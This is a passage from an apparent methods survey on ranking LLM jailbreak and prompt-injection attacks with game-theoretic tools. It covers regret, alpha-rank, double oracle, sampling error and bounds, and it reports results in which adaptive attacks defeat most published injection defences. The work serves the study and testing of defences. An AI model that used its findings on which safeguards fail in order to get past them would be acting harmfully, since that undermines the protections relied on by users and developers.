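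This objection is weaker for red teaming than for Atari, because developers choose defences to make attacks fail, whereas nobody chooses video games to make a program fail. A narrow choice of targets therefore suits a red team that wants to beat careful developers, but not one studying harm across the market.

Lanctot and colleagues also object that the evaluator loses control of the weights. If copies make no difference, nobody can give a task more influence by including it twice. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with the weights that Nash averaging produces.

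An evaluator can regain some control by setting a minimum weight for each target. Suppose every model in the worked table must have at least 10%. The defender puts the remaining weight on Llama 2, for a total of 80%. DeepInception then scores 0.322 and PAP 0.312, so PAP's regret falls from 0.08 to 0.01. But the minimum brings back the problem with copies. If we add a second Vicuna, also with at least 10%, PAP leads by 0.390 to 0.324. Minimum weights should therefore apply to families of models, which the evaluator has to define by hand.

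Real duplicates are rarely exact, since two fine-tuned versions of a model will differ in at least a few cells. If a new target differs from an existing one by at most $\varepsilon$ in every cell, the value of a zero-sum game can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and cannot rise. An individual method's regret, however, can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose we add a copy of Vicuna that differs only in that DeepInception succeeds on 14 of 50 goals instead of 16. This makes it slightly safer than Llama 2 against DeepInception, so the defender gives it 10% of the weight, and PAP's regret falls from 0.08 to zero. Liu and colleagues found that rankings got worse only gradually in their tests with near-copies of prompts, but they have no guarantee that this always happens.

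### Voting and alpha-rank

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the agents. They favour *maximal lotteries* among the voting rules they compare. For each pair of agents, this rule counts how many more tasks rank the first above the second than the reverse. It then uses these margins as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and solves for the equilibrium. An agent that beats every other agent head to head wins outright.

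With the three models in the worked table as voters, DeepInception is such a winner because it is the best attack on both Llama 2 and Qwen3. Adding one copy of Vicuna makes the vote between DeepInception and PAP a 2–2 tie, and a second copy puts PAP ahead by 3–2. Under voting rules of this kind, copying a candidate doesn't affect the result, but copying a voter can. Lanctot and colleagues intend this, because an evaluator gives a task more weight by giving it extra votes. Liu and colleagues consider protection against copied candidates alone insufficient for a leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts.

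Voting also ignores the size of each lead. PAP's lead over DeepInception on Vicuna, 1.00 to 0.32, counts no more than DeepInception's lead over PAP on Llama 2, 0.30 to 0.22. Ignoring size lets voting combine scores in different units, such as points in different video games. Success rates from one experiment already share a unit, so discarding the sizes isn't worthwhile there. Voting seems more useful for combining studies that used different judges, since it uses only the order of the attacks within each study.

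In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. They object that Nash equilibria are hard to compute outside zero-sum games, that there may be several, and that players who keep adapting often never reach one. Their model has a population for each player, with every member using the same strategy. Occasionally a member tries a different strategy, which tends to spread if its payoff is higher and die out if its payoff is lower. A parameter, $\alpha$, sets how strongly payoffs affect this. Strategies are ranked by the share of time that the populations spend on each in the long run. The ranking is unique, and the method works with any number of players and handles cycles.

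In the toy game with a large $\alpha$, at any moment exactly one side can improve its payoff by switching, so the populations cycle through the four pairs of attack and defence, spending a quarter of their time on each. The story and cipher attacks therefore tie with half the time each. But if we add a renamed copy of the cipher attack, the story attack gets $3/7$ of the time and each version of the cipher attack gets $2/7$, so the story attack ranks first.

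Alpha-rank also gives weight to strategies that serve only as a route to other strategies. If we add attack C instead of the copy, the populations spend a quarter of their time on it, although its equilibrium regret is 0.12. C beats each of the other attacks against one of the defences, so attackers who adapt in small steps pass through it. Alpha-rank is therefore better suited to predicting which attacks a defender will meet during an arms race than to choosing a red team's attack.

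## Attacks and defences missing from the population

Omitting an attack or model from the table can change equilibrium regret a great deal, although adding copies of existing ones does not. The worked table has eight attacks and three models, far fewer than researchers have published, and more will follow. A ranking by regret is useful outside the table only if regret within the population is informative about regret against all possible attacks and defences.

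### The worked game without Llama 2

Suppose Nguyen and colleagues had tested only Vicuna and Qwen3. If the defender uses Vicuna with probability $q$ and Qwen3 otherwise, the three strongest attacks succeed at these rates:

- DeepInception: $0.32q+0.50(1-q)=0.50-0.18q$
- AutoDAN: $0.64q+0.46(1-q)=0.46+0.18q$
- PAP: $1.00q+0.36(1-q)=0.36+0.64q$

The defender wants to minimise the largest of these. At $q=1/9$, DeepInception and AutoDAN both succeed 48% of the time and PAP 43%. An attacker who chooses between DeepInception and AutoDAN with equal probability also succeeds 48% of the time on either model, so this is the equilibrium. Like the earlier regrets, these figures are new calculations from the published success rates.

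| Attack | Regret with Llama 2 | Regret without Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.30 | 0 |
| PAP | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GCG | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Rewriting | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ICA | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Low-resource languages | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Removing Llama 2 moves AutoDAN from joint last to joint first on equilibrium regret, because AutoDAN never succeeds on Llama 2. The uniform average is much steadier here. PAP leads with or without Llama 2, and AutoDAN only moves from third to second. Equilibrium regret puts its weight on the few targets that a good defender would use, so it depends heavily on those few being in the table.

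A missing attack distorts the scores less if its absence doesn't change the defender's choice. Without DeepInception, the defender would still use Llama 2, and regret would be measured against PAP's 0.22. Every remaining attack's regret would fall by 0.08, so their order would not change.

A missing attack that changes which models the defender uses can also change the ranking of the methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested one candidate outside their main table by sending each unmodified request to Llama 2 a hundred times. The same judge found at least one success on 50% of the requests (a rough reading by hand gave 42%). That is higher than DeepInception's 30%, though with a hundred responses per goal instead of one. They did not test repetition on the other two models, and the ranking depends on how well it would work there. If it works on more than half the goals on both, the defender stays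 with Llama 2 and all eight regrets rise by 0.20. If it works on half the goals on Vicuna but only 10% on Qwen3, the defender uses Llama 2 two thirds of the time and Qwen3 the rest, and AutoDAN overtakes PAIR and low-resource languages.

### Defences that nobody has tried to break

The attacks most likely to be missing are those built for a particular defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive methods to attack 12 published defences. Some were defences against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The attacks came from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, who competed in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

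The reported attack success rates for most of the defences had been near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive search reached 96%.

These headline figures can't serve as a row in a payoff table. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark that its own developers had used, with an attack they expected to work on it, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. Their results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, come closer to what a game needs. There they ran one fixed attack and one adaptive search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, on a common set of 80 scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model,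 the results were:

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Spotlighting | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| PromptGuard | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Model Armor | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Protect AI | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| MELON | 0 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

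(The Protect AI row leaves out scenarios in which the filter had removed the information the attacker was after.)

If the table held only the fixed attack, the defender would use MELON or PIGuard, and the value of the game and the fixed attack's regret would both be 0. With the adaptive search included, the defender uses PIGuard, and both are 0.71.

The contrast is sharper if an ordinary task that the agent no longer completes counts as much against the defender as a successful attack. Against the fixed attack alone, MELON is the best choice, with a total loss of 0.16. Against the adaptive search, its loss is 1.05, which is worse than having no defence (1.00). Prompt sandwiching and PromptGuard do best there, at 0.96 each. A defender who relied on the table of fixed attacks would give up ordinary tasks for protection that a determined attacker can mostly get around.

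A table that is only partly adaptive can be just as misleading. If researchers have tuned attacks against every defence except MELON, and none of these attacks works on MELON, the defender will always use MELON, and every attack will have a score of zero and a regret of zero. MELON's advantage would be that nobody had yet tuned an attack against it. Any new defence enters the table with the same advantage, and the equilibrium will favour it because the defender chooses the column where attacks score lowest.

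The choice of underlying model can also hide the problem. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with any of the seven defences or with none, so the undefended model would look perfectly safe in a table of fixed attacks. But the adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, and 75% of the time with no defence.

The adaptive search is also not the strongest possible attack. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. This comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against a single automated run, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Still, an analyst who stopped at the search would have overestimated the defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, only fail to show that it is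 broken.

Sometimes the missing attack is a longer version of one already in the table. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studies defences meant to stop people from removing a model's safeguards by further training. Researchers typically test these defences against a fixed amount of training, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

Defences can be missing too. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks, so adding them to the table without penalising them for the tasks they can't do would repeat the problem with the target that refuses everything.

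### How game analysts look for missing strategies

Game theorists have the same problem with poker and other large games, where nobody can list every strategy. Their standard approach is to let the table grow. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, survey the main family of methods, which Marc Lanctot and others introduced under that name in 2017. It works like this:

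1. Start with a few strategies on each side, run every pair, and fill in the payoff table.
2. Choose a mixture for each side from the table, usually the equilibrium.
3. Hold the defender's mixture fixed and search for the attack that does best against it. Search in the same way for the defence that does best against the attacker's mixture.
4. Add the new strategies, run the missing pairs, and go back to step 2. Stop when neither search finds an improvement, or when the budget runs out.

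The search in step 3 is the "response oracle". With exact searches and equilibrium mixtures, the method is called *double oracle*.

In the worked game, the loop can start with only AutoDAN and Qwen3, where the success rate is 0.46. The best attack on Qwen3 is DeepInception, at 0.50, and the best defence against AutoDAN is Llama 2, at 0. Adding both gives a table of two attacks and two models, whose equilibrium is DeepInception against Llama 2. Searching all eight attacks and all three models again finds nothing better for either side, so the loop has reached the equilibrium of the full game after one round, without adding PAP or Vicuna.

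It went smoothly because each search could go through a complete list. In any finite game, double oracle ends at an equilibrium of the full game, although it may have to add every strategy first. Attacks on language models have no complete list, so the search in step 3 is itself a red-teaming effort and may miss the best attack. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that an imperfect search gives only a lower bound on how much a player could gain by deviating. They cite the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for the result, meaning that the analyst's resources were not enough to find an improvement. This is close to Nasr and colleagues' view of what a test can show about a defence.

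### Regret in the small game and in the full game

The analyst may also have to stop early, and the equilibrium found by then can be a poor guide to the full game. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the equilibrium's regret in the full game does not necessarily fall as the table grows. In the worst case, it rises until the last round.

Wang, Ma and Wellman built a small example by hand in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Both players choose from the same three strategies, and one player's loss is the other's gain. The row player receives:

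| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the analyst knows only strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1, so in equilibrium both players use strategy 2. In the full game, either player could then gain 5 by switching to strategy 3, so the pair's total regret is 10, the highest of any pair drawn from strategies 1 and 2. If both players used strategy 1 instead, each could gain only 2, for a total regret of 4.

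They recommend judging a population by its *minimum-regret constrained profile*, the pair of mixtures from the small game that has the least regret in the full game. Here, that is strategy 1 for both players. Adding strategies cannot raise this minimum regret, and it reaches zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game.

For attacks and defences in a zero-sum game, the total regret of mixtures $x$ and $y$ is the sum of the earlier gains $g_A$ and $g_D$, which simplifies to

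$$\rho(x,y)=\max_{i} u(i,y)-\min_{j} u(x,j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over all attacks and targets, including those missing from the small game. Without Llama 2, the equilibrium of the worked game has a regret of zero in its own table. In the full table, a defender who switched to Llama 2 would cut the success rate of the DeepInception and AutoDAN mixture from 0.48 to 0.15, so the regret is 0.33. The minimum-regret alternative has the attacker always use DeepInception, which still gets 0.30 on Llama 2. That brings the regret down to 0.18.

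But this doesn't correct the ranking of attacks. The first term of the formula depends only on the defender's mixture and the second only on the attacker's, so the analyst can minimise them separately. When a defence is missing, only the second term changes. The defender's half of the minimum-regret profile is still $1/9$ on Vicuna and $8/9$ on Qwen3, and AutoDAN still ties for first when scored against that mixture. When an attack is missing, the defender's half can change. With only the fixed attack in the AgentDojo table, the defender is indifferent between MELON and PIGuard, but accounting for the adaptive search makes PIGuard the better choice. The analyst must already have run the adaptive search to know that, because finding the minimum-regret profile requires knowledge of the strategies missing from the small game.

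Missing attacks and defences can matter even when the table is large. Wang, Ma and Wellman studied Leduc poker, a simplified two-player game small enough for an exact search. They pooled the strategies from nine runs of three methods, 1,350 for each player, and measured regret against the pool alone. By this measure, mixtures produced by fictitious play looked less exploitable than the other methods' mixtures, but they were more exploitable in the full game. They suggest that fictitious play, which trains each new strategy against an even mixture of the old ones, produces strategies that the other methods' strategies are bad at exploiting. A defence trained on a broad collection of published attacks could look safe in a benchmark of published attacks for much the same reason.

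So the premise fails in general. Regret against a fixed mixture of targets gives a lower bound, since a better attack can only raise the standard against which regret is measured. But if the mixture can change, the ranking of the attacks can change too.

Some evidence suggests that a less exact equilibrium is a safer guide while the table is still growing. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, stop the equilibrium search early, which leaves some weight on strategies that the exact equilibrium would drop. In Leduc poker, the resulting mixtures had more regret in the small game but less in the full one, and training new strategies against them made faster progress. Stopping much too early made results worse again. Always training against the minimum-regret profile did not work best either, because that profile barely changes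 from round to round and the search keeps finding similar strategies. These results give a red team a reason to spread the defender's weight somewhat more widely than the equilibrium does, at least until every defence in the table has faced a serious attempt to break it.

### One strategy or a source of strategies

Adaptive attacks belong in the population, and there are two ways to include them. The whole procedure can be one row, with each cell giving the success rate it reaches after adapting to that cell's target. Or the procedure can serve as the search in step 3, outside the table, with each attack it produces as a row.

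Treating a tuning procedure as one row, or each attack it produces as a separate row, can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are five defences, and the procedure produces one attack for each. A tuned attack succeeds on 90% of goals against the defence it was tuned for and 10% against each of the others. A general-purpose attack succeeds on 30% against all five. If the procedure is one row, it scores 0.9 against every defence, and the general attack has a regret of 0.6. If the five tuned attacks are separate rows and the defender uses the five defences equally often, each tuned attack scores $(0.9+4\times 0.1)/5=0.26$. The general attack scores 0.3, so it ranks first with a regret of zero.

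The single row suits an attacker who can study the defence first, and the separate rows suit one who cannot.

Using a single row for an adaptive attack has drawbacks. An attack that adapts well is likely to be the best on every target, so the defender will choose the target that resists it longest. The fixed attacks will then be ranked only by their success on that target. In the AgentDojo table that target is PIGuard, and any two fixed attacks that both fail on PIGuard would tie, even if their results on other targets were very different.

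The single row also needs a fair query budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacking model see a defender's earlier responses and change its approach over several rounds. When they counted only its first turn, it succeeded 0–1% of the time. Counting only the first turn removes the later attempts as well as the adaptation, so the comparison can't show how much of the success came from adapting and how much from trying again. Comparing a search of up to 800 queries with a fixed attack has the same problem. Giving the fixed attack as many attempts would separate the two effects.

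The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters, so the same search with and without it counts as two different rows. With a Llama model behind MELON, Nasr and colleagues' search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of how MELON works.

Attacks learned through training give the analyst even more choices about what counts as a row. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve both a defender and an attacker that reads each response before writing the next prompt. Wen and colleagues also train the two sides against each other. The finished attacker and each version saved during training could be separate rows. The whole training run could also be a row if the analyst repeats it against every target.

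When the table's rows are individual attacks, the procedure that generated them has no regret of its own, so the analyst has to score it by what it adds to the game. A natural measure is how much the game's value rises when the procedure's attacks are added to the table, with every procedure starting from the same table and using the same number of queries. Wang, Ma and Wellman insist on using the same measure for all the methods compared. In one of their examples, two methods had added exactly the same strategies, but one seemed better because the analyst had judged each by its own kind of mixture.

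Separate rows for tuned attacks also go out of date unnoticed. When a new defence is added to the table, the analyst can fill every cell by running the old tuned attacks on it, and the defence will look strong because none of those attacks was made for it. If the procedure is a single row, its cell for the new defence stays empty until somebody runs the procedure against that defence.

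## Sampling error when every payoff costs many model queries

Each new attack or defence adds a row or column of cells to fill, and what goes into each cell is an estimate. The bill for a table is the number of cells, times the goals per cell, times the model calls per goal. The last factor varies enormously between attacks. For the worked table, Nguyen and colleagues used these settings:

| Attack | Target responses per goal | Other work per goal |
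|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 | none |
| ICA | 1 | none |
| Low-resource languages | 4 | translation in both directions |
| PAP | 5 | paraphrases from a second model |
| PAIR | up to 9 | a second model rewrites, a third scores |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | the target also rephrases and checks for refusals |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 100 steps with 256 candidate prompts each |
| GCG | 1 | 250 steps with 512 candidate suffixes each |

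The eight attacks together need at most 47 target responses per goal, or 7,050 for 50 goals and three models. This count excludes most of the work, which is scoring candidates. GCG scores 128,000 candidates per goal before it produces its one response, and AutoDAN scores 25,600, for a total of about 23 million over the whole table.

Each goal adds only one success or failure to a cell, however many queries the attack makes. The adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo could use 800 queries on each of 80 scenarios. Running it against eight systems would take up to 512,000 queries to produce 640 results, which fill a single row. An attack with a lower query limit is a different strategy, so reducing the queries per goal would measure a different row. Evaluators can reduce the total only by using fewer goals or measuring fewer cells.

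### What 50 goals can resolve

A success rate on 50 goals estimates the rate the attack would have on all the goals that the list stands for. The typical size of the sampling error is the *standard error*, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a true rate $p$ and $n$ independently drawn goals. It is about 0.065 for DeepInception's 0.30 on Llama 2 and 0.059 for PAP's 0.22. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

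$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70+0.22\times 0.78}{50}}\approx 0.087.$$

PAP's equilibrium regret consists entirely of this 0.08 gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.25. Even if 0.30 and 0.22 were the true rates, PAP would tie or come out ahead about one time in five if the experiment were repeated with 50 new goals.

Researchers usually plan experiments to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a gap of 0.08 at these rates, that takes roughly 470 goals per cell. With 50 goals, the power is about 15%. HarmBench has 510 goals, which is enough, but the MLCommons benchmark has only 264. Running the whole worked table on 470 goals would take about 66,000 target responses and 217 million scored candidates.

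Larger gaps between attacks are less likely to result from sampling error. AutoDAN, rewriting and ICA all failed on all 50 goals against Llama 2. An attack with a true success rate above 6% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so, so these three almost certainly belong well below DeepInception. The order of the top two remains uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim that any of their differences is statistically significant.

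### Using the same goals for both attacks

The calculation above treats the two samples as independent, but both attacks faced the same 50 goals. Some goals are easier than others for any attack, and a shared list removes that source of variation from the comparison. Only the goals on which the attacks disagree affect the gap. If $b$ is the fraction of goals on which only DeepInception works and $c$ the fraction on which only PAP works, the standard error of the gap is

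$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If DeepInception succeeds wherever PAP does, then $b=0.08$ and $c=0$. The standard error falls to 0.038, and about 90 goals are enough for 80% power. If the two attacks never succeed on the same goal, the standard error rises to 0.101 and about 630 goals are needed. Testing both attacks on the same goals therefore reduces the standard error when they tend to succeed on the same ones and increases it when they tend to succeed on different ones. The published totals don't show which is true here.

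Even if DeepInception succeeded on every goal that the other attack did, 50 goals would be too few to show which attack is better. The attacks would differ on four goals, all in DeepInception's favour. If they were equally good, four differences would all favour the same attack one time in eight.

Repeating attacks on the same goals can partly substitute for adding new goals. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success on every goal. Ten runs on each of 50 goals then give as much information as one run on each of 500. If the attack instead always succeeds on 30% of goals and always fails on the rest, nine of the ten runs on each goal add no information. Most attacks probably fall in between. If the analyst cares only about those 50 goals, repetition is enough, because the only error left comes from randomness in the attack and the model.

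### Why regret comes out too high

Regret compares each attack with the best one, and the analyst finds the best one by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. An attack is more likely to come out on top if its errors happen to be in its favour. If $\hat u_i$ is the estimated score of attack $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat u_i\big]\ \ge\ \max_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_i\big],$$

so the standard against which every attack is measured is too high on average.

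Suppose eight attacks all have a true success rate of 0.3 against the defender's choice. On 50 goals, each estimate has a standard error of 0.065, and the largest of eight independent normal errors averages about 1.42 standard errors. The apparent leader will score about 0.39, and the average regret of the eight will be about 0.09, although every true regret is zero. This error grows with the number of equal attacks, to about 0.12 with 19 and 0.13 with 30. It shrinks slowly as goals are added, to about 0.03 for eight attacks on 470 goals. Using the same goals for every attack also reduces it if the attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

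In the worked table, only DeepInception, PAP and GCG could plausibly be the best method on Llama 2, with 15, 11 and 9 successes. If all three had the same true success rate, chance alone would put the highest score about 0.05 above their average, compared with the 0.07 observed for DeepInception.

The defender's choice biases the estimated value of the game in the opposite direction. Among equally vulnerable models, the one that looks safest will usually have resisted more of the sampled attacks by chance, so the estimated success rates against it are too low. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Worst-case per-target regret takes a second maximum, over the targets, which adds to its upward bias.

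The analyst can guard against this by splitting the goals in half, using one half to find the equilibrium and the leading attack, and the other to score every attack. The leader's good luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so its lead over any given rival is no longer inflated. However, scores from each half have standard errors about 1.4 times as large as scores from the full list would.

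### How far an estimated equilibrium can be from a real one

Sampling error also affects the equilibrium itself. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved a simple bound on the damage. Let $\tau$ be the largest error in any cell, and let $x$ and $y$ be the attacker's and defender's equilibrium mixtures in the estimated game. For any attack $i$,

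$$u(i,y)\ \le\ \hat u(i,y)+\tau\ \le\ \hat u(x,y)+\tau\ \le\ u(x,y)+2\tau.$$

The first step allows for an underestimate of attack $i$'s payoff. The middle step holds because $x$ is a best response in the estimated game. The last step allows for an overestimate of the equilibrium mixture's payoff. The same argument works for the defender, so in the true game neither side can gain more than $2\tau$ by switching strategies. Such a pair of strategies is called a *$2\tau$-equilibrium*.

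To make use of this, the analyst needs a limit on $\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for averages of independent results between 0 and 1. The chance that a single cell is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2n\tau^2}$. Adding up this chance over $N$ cells and keeping the total below $\delta$ requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

Estimating all 24 cells of the worked table to within $\tau=0.05$ with 95% confidence takes 1,374 goals per cell. This guarantees that no player can gain more than 0.10 by switching strategy, but 0.10 is still larger than the gap between DeepInception and PAP. With the 50 goals that Nguyen and colleagues used, $\tau$ is 0.26, and the possible gain of 0.52 exceeds the value of the game.

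Tuyls and colleagues got similarly modest guarantees. For three versions of AlphaGo that had played each other between 63 and 133 times per pair, they could say with 78% confidence that every win rate was within 0.15 of the truth. For a small poker game, they had 100 samples per cell and calculated that they would need 886,000 per cell for 95% confidence in an error of at most 0.05. The poker figure is so high because the required number of samples grows with the square of the payoff range, which is 26 units in that game but only 1 for success rates.

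Their calculation assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which is false when every attack faces the same goals. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its example, the weather affects every player's payoff, so all payoffs rise and fall together. The paper's bound, which gives the figure of 1,374, requires only that the draws of the weather be independent. In red teaming, the corresponding requirement is that the goals be drawn independently.

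The bound is conservative because it covers the noisiest possible results and the worst combination of errors. In simulations of small games, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues shrank their error bounds to 62.5% of the calculated size, and the bounds still held at least as often as guaranteed. Error falls with the square root of the sample size, so reaching a given bound would take only about 40% as many samples. The noise in those games was different from the noise in success rates, so the saving may not be the same for a jailbreak benchmark.

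### When a small error moves the weights

A $2\tau$-equilibrium can still have weights far from those of the true equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three programs. Program 1 beats program 2 and program 2 beats program 3, each by 1.5 in log-odds (a win rate of about 82%), and programs 1 and 3 are almost exactly even.

If program 3 has a tiny edge over program 1, the three form a cycle. The equilibrium puts almost half its weight on each of programs 1 and 3 and very little on program 2, and all three get a rating of 0. If program 1 has the tiny edge instead, it beats both others and gets all the weight. This small change in the match between programs 1 and 3 lowers program 2's rating to −1.5, even though program 2's own results have hardly changed.

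A small change in the worked table would cause a jump of this kind. The defender uses only Llama 2 because DeepInception succeeded on 15 goals there and 16 on Vicuna. If the true success rates equalled the published ones and the cells varied independently, DeepInception would succeed on fewer goals on Vicuna than on Llama 2 in about 37% of repeat experiments. The defender would then usually add Vicuna to its mixture, and PAP, which succeeded on every goal on Vicuna, would have zero regret.

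### Resampling the results

The *bootstrap* can show how fragile a ranking is without new model calls. It treats the collected data as the whole population and draws new samples from them. Li and Wellman resample their random seeds this way, then rebuild the payoff table and recalculate equilibrium regret each time. They store every payoff they have already simulated, so each repetition takes little compute.

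For a red-teaming table, the analyst would draw 50 goals from the original 50 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. Every cell should use the same draw, which preserves the overlap between attacks. The analyst then solves the game again, records each attack's regret, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times, with a new draw each time. For an attack that trains its own model, the training runs need resampling as well.

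This requires the result for each goal, but the worked table has only totals. A rough version draws each cell independently at its published rate. By a normal approximation, PAP has zero regret in about half of the repetitions. This happens when PAP matches DeepInception on Llama 2 or when Vicuna enters the defender's mixture. Publishing PAP's regret as 0.08 without an interval would therefore be misleading.

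The bootstrap does not guarantee accurate intervals at any given sample size. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues expect it to give tighter intervals than methods like theirs in most cases, but warn that it can be too optimistic, for example when the data are skewed. In red teaming, this is a problem when an attack never succeeds. AutoDAN failed on all 50 goals against Llama 2, so every resample gives a success rate of 0 and the bootstrap interval has zero width, even though the true rate could be as high as 6%.

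The bootstrap also doesn't correct the upward bias in regret. If eight attacks are equally good but one scores highest by chance, each resample adds new noise and takes the maximum again, so the average lead in the resamples is larger than the lead in the data.

### Sampling in rounds

*Progressive sampling* spends the budget in stages. The version that Areyan Viqueria and colleagues developed works like this:

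1. Run every cell on a first batch of goals and calculate the error bound.
2. Drop any strategy that is worse than another by more than twice the bound, whatever the other side does.
3. Run the remaining cells on a batch twice as large, and repeat until the bound is small enough or the budget runs out.

The method divides the allowed chance of failure among the rounds. Without this division, an analyst who keeps adding goals and stops as soon as a gap looks significant will find too many false gaps. If the method finishes with an error bound of $\varepsilon$, then with the chosen confidence, its list of candidates contains every true equilibrium and neither player can gain more than $4\varepsilon$ by switching away from any candidate.

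In the worked table, PAP beats ICA and rewriting by at least 0.22 on every model. If we take the published rates as true and ignore the allowance for several rounds, the method could drop these two attacks after about 280 goals per cell, low-resource languages after about 340, and PAIR after about 700. Dropping Vicuna would take more than 34,000 goals per cell, because its rate under DeepInception differs from Llama 2's by only 0.02.

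Pruning works best in large tables. For the same total number of samples, progressive sampling gave tighter bounds than uniform sampling in tests on random games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs to estimate. With 8 or 24 payoffs, uniform sampling was slightly better when the target error was small. These tests covered only equilibria in which each player sticks to one strategy. Equilibria in which players mix strategies allow less pruning, because a strategy that looks poor against one opponent may still be part of a mixture.

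### Measuring only the cells that matter

Lanier and colleagues take a different approach, which is to measure a few cells and predict the rest. They designed their method, *Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling* (RWPS), for the growing games described earlier. It has four steps:

1. Give each strategy a numerical description. This can summarise how the strategy behaves in a fixed set of test situations, or it can simply be a label.
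2. Train several small neural networks on all the cells measured so far. Their average prediction fills each empty cell, and their disagreement measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Solve many versions of the game, with the empty cells drawn at random around their predictions. Average the equilibrium weights, then mix in some uniform weight so that every strategy keeps a chance.
4. Score each empty cell by the attack's weight times the defence's weight times the uncertainty, and measure the cell with the highest score. Some of the time (15% by default), measure a random cell instead.

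The random choices guard against cases where two attacks have the same description but very different success rates. Lanier and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule based only on descriptions and past measurements is guaranteed to find the better attack in such cases.

Tuyls and colleagues' bound is useless for this method, because the largest error will usually be in a cell that nobody measured. Lanier and colleagues replace it with one that weights each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy in question. If $\hat y$ is the defender's estimated equilibrium mixture, then in the true game the attacker can gain at most

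$$2\max_i\sum_j \hat y_j\,\big|\hat u_{ij}-u_{ij}\big|$$

by switching, plus any error from solving the game only approximately. The defender's bound has the same form, with the attacker's weights. An error in a column that the defender never uses adds nothing to the attacker's bound, however large it is.

It follows that only some cells can affect either player's regret. For the attacker, these are all the attacks against the defences in the support, and for the defender, all the defences against the attacks in the support. With $n_A$ attacks, $n_D$ defences, and supports of $s_A$ and $s_D$, the number of such cells is

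$$B^*=n_D s_A+n_A s_D-s_A s_D.$$

With 19 attacks, 12 defences and three strategies in each support, $36+57-9=84$ of the 228 cells involve at least one support strategy. In the worked table, where each support contains one strategy, 10 of the 24 cells do.

An analyst doesn't know the supports in advance, but can find them by solving the game with predictions in the empty cells, measuring any required cells that are still missing, and solving again. Lanier and colleagues prove that this procedure stops after at most $n_A+n_D$ rounds and never needs more cells than the full table contains.

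They tested RWPS on artificial games with 21 strategies per side and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The pool grew over twelve iterations, and each method could measure 5% of the cells per iteration. In a game where payoffs depended smoothly on the strategies' descriptions, exploitability fell to 0.024 with RWPS, compared with 0.113 when cells were chosen at random and the empty ones were all filled with the same value. Measuring the full table took three times as much sampling and gave 0.036, but the difference from RWPS was not statistically significant.

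The full table did better than RWPS (0.045 against 0.082) in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides soldiers among battlefields. The equilibrium mixed 12 strategies on each side, so 360 of the 441 cells mattered and few could be skipped. The payoffs were also harder to predict. RWPS could have the same problem on red-teaming tables with many near-equal attacks and defences.

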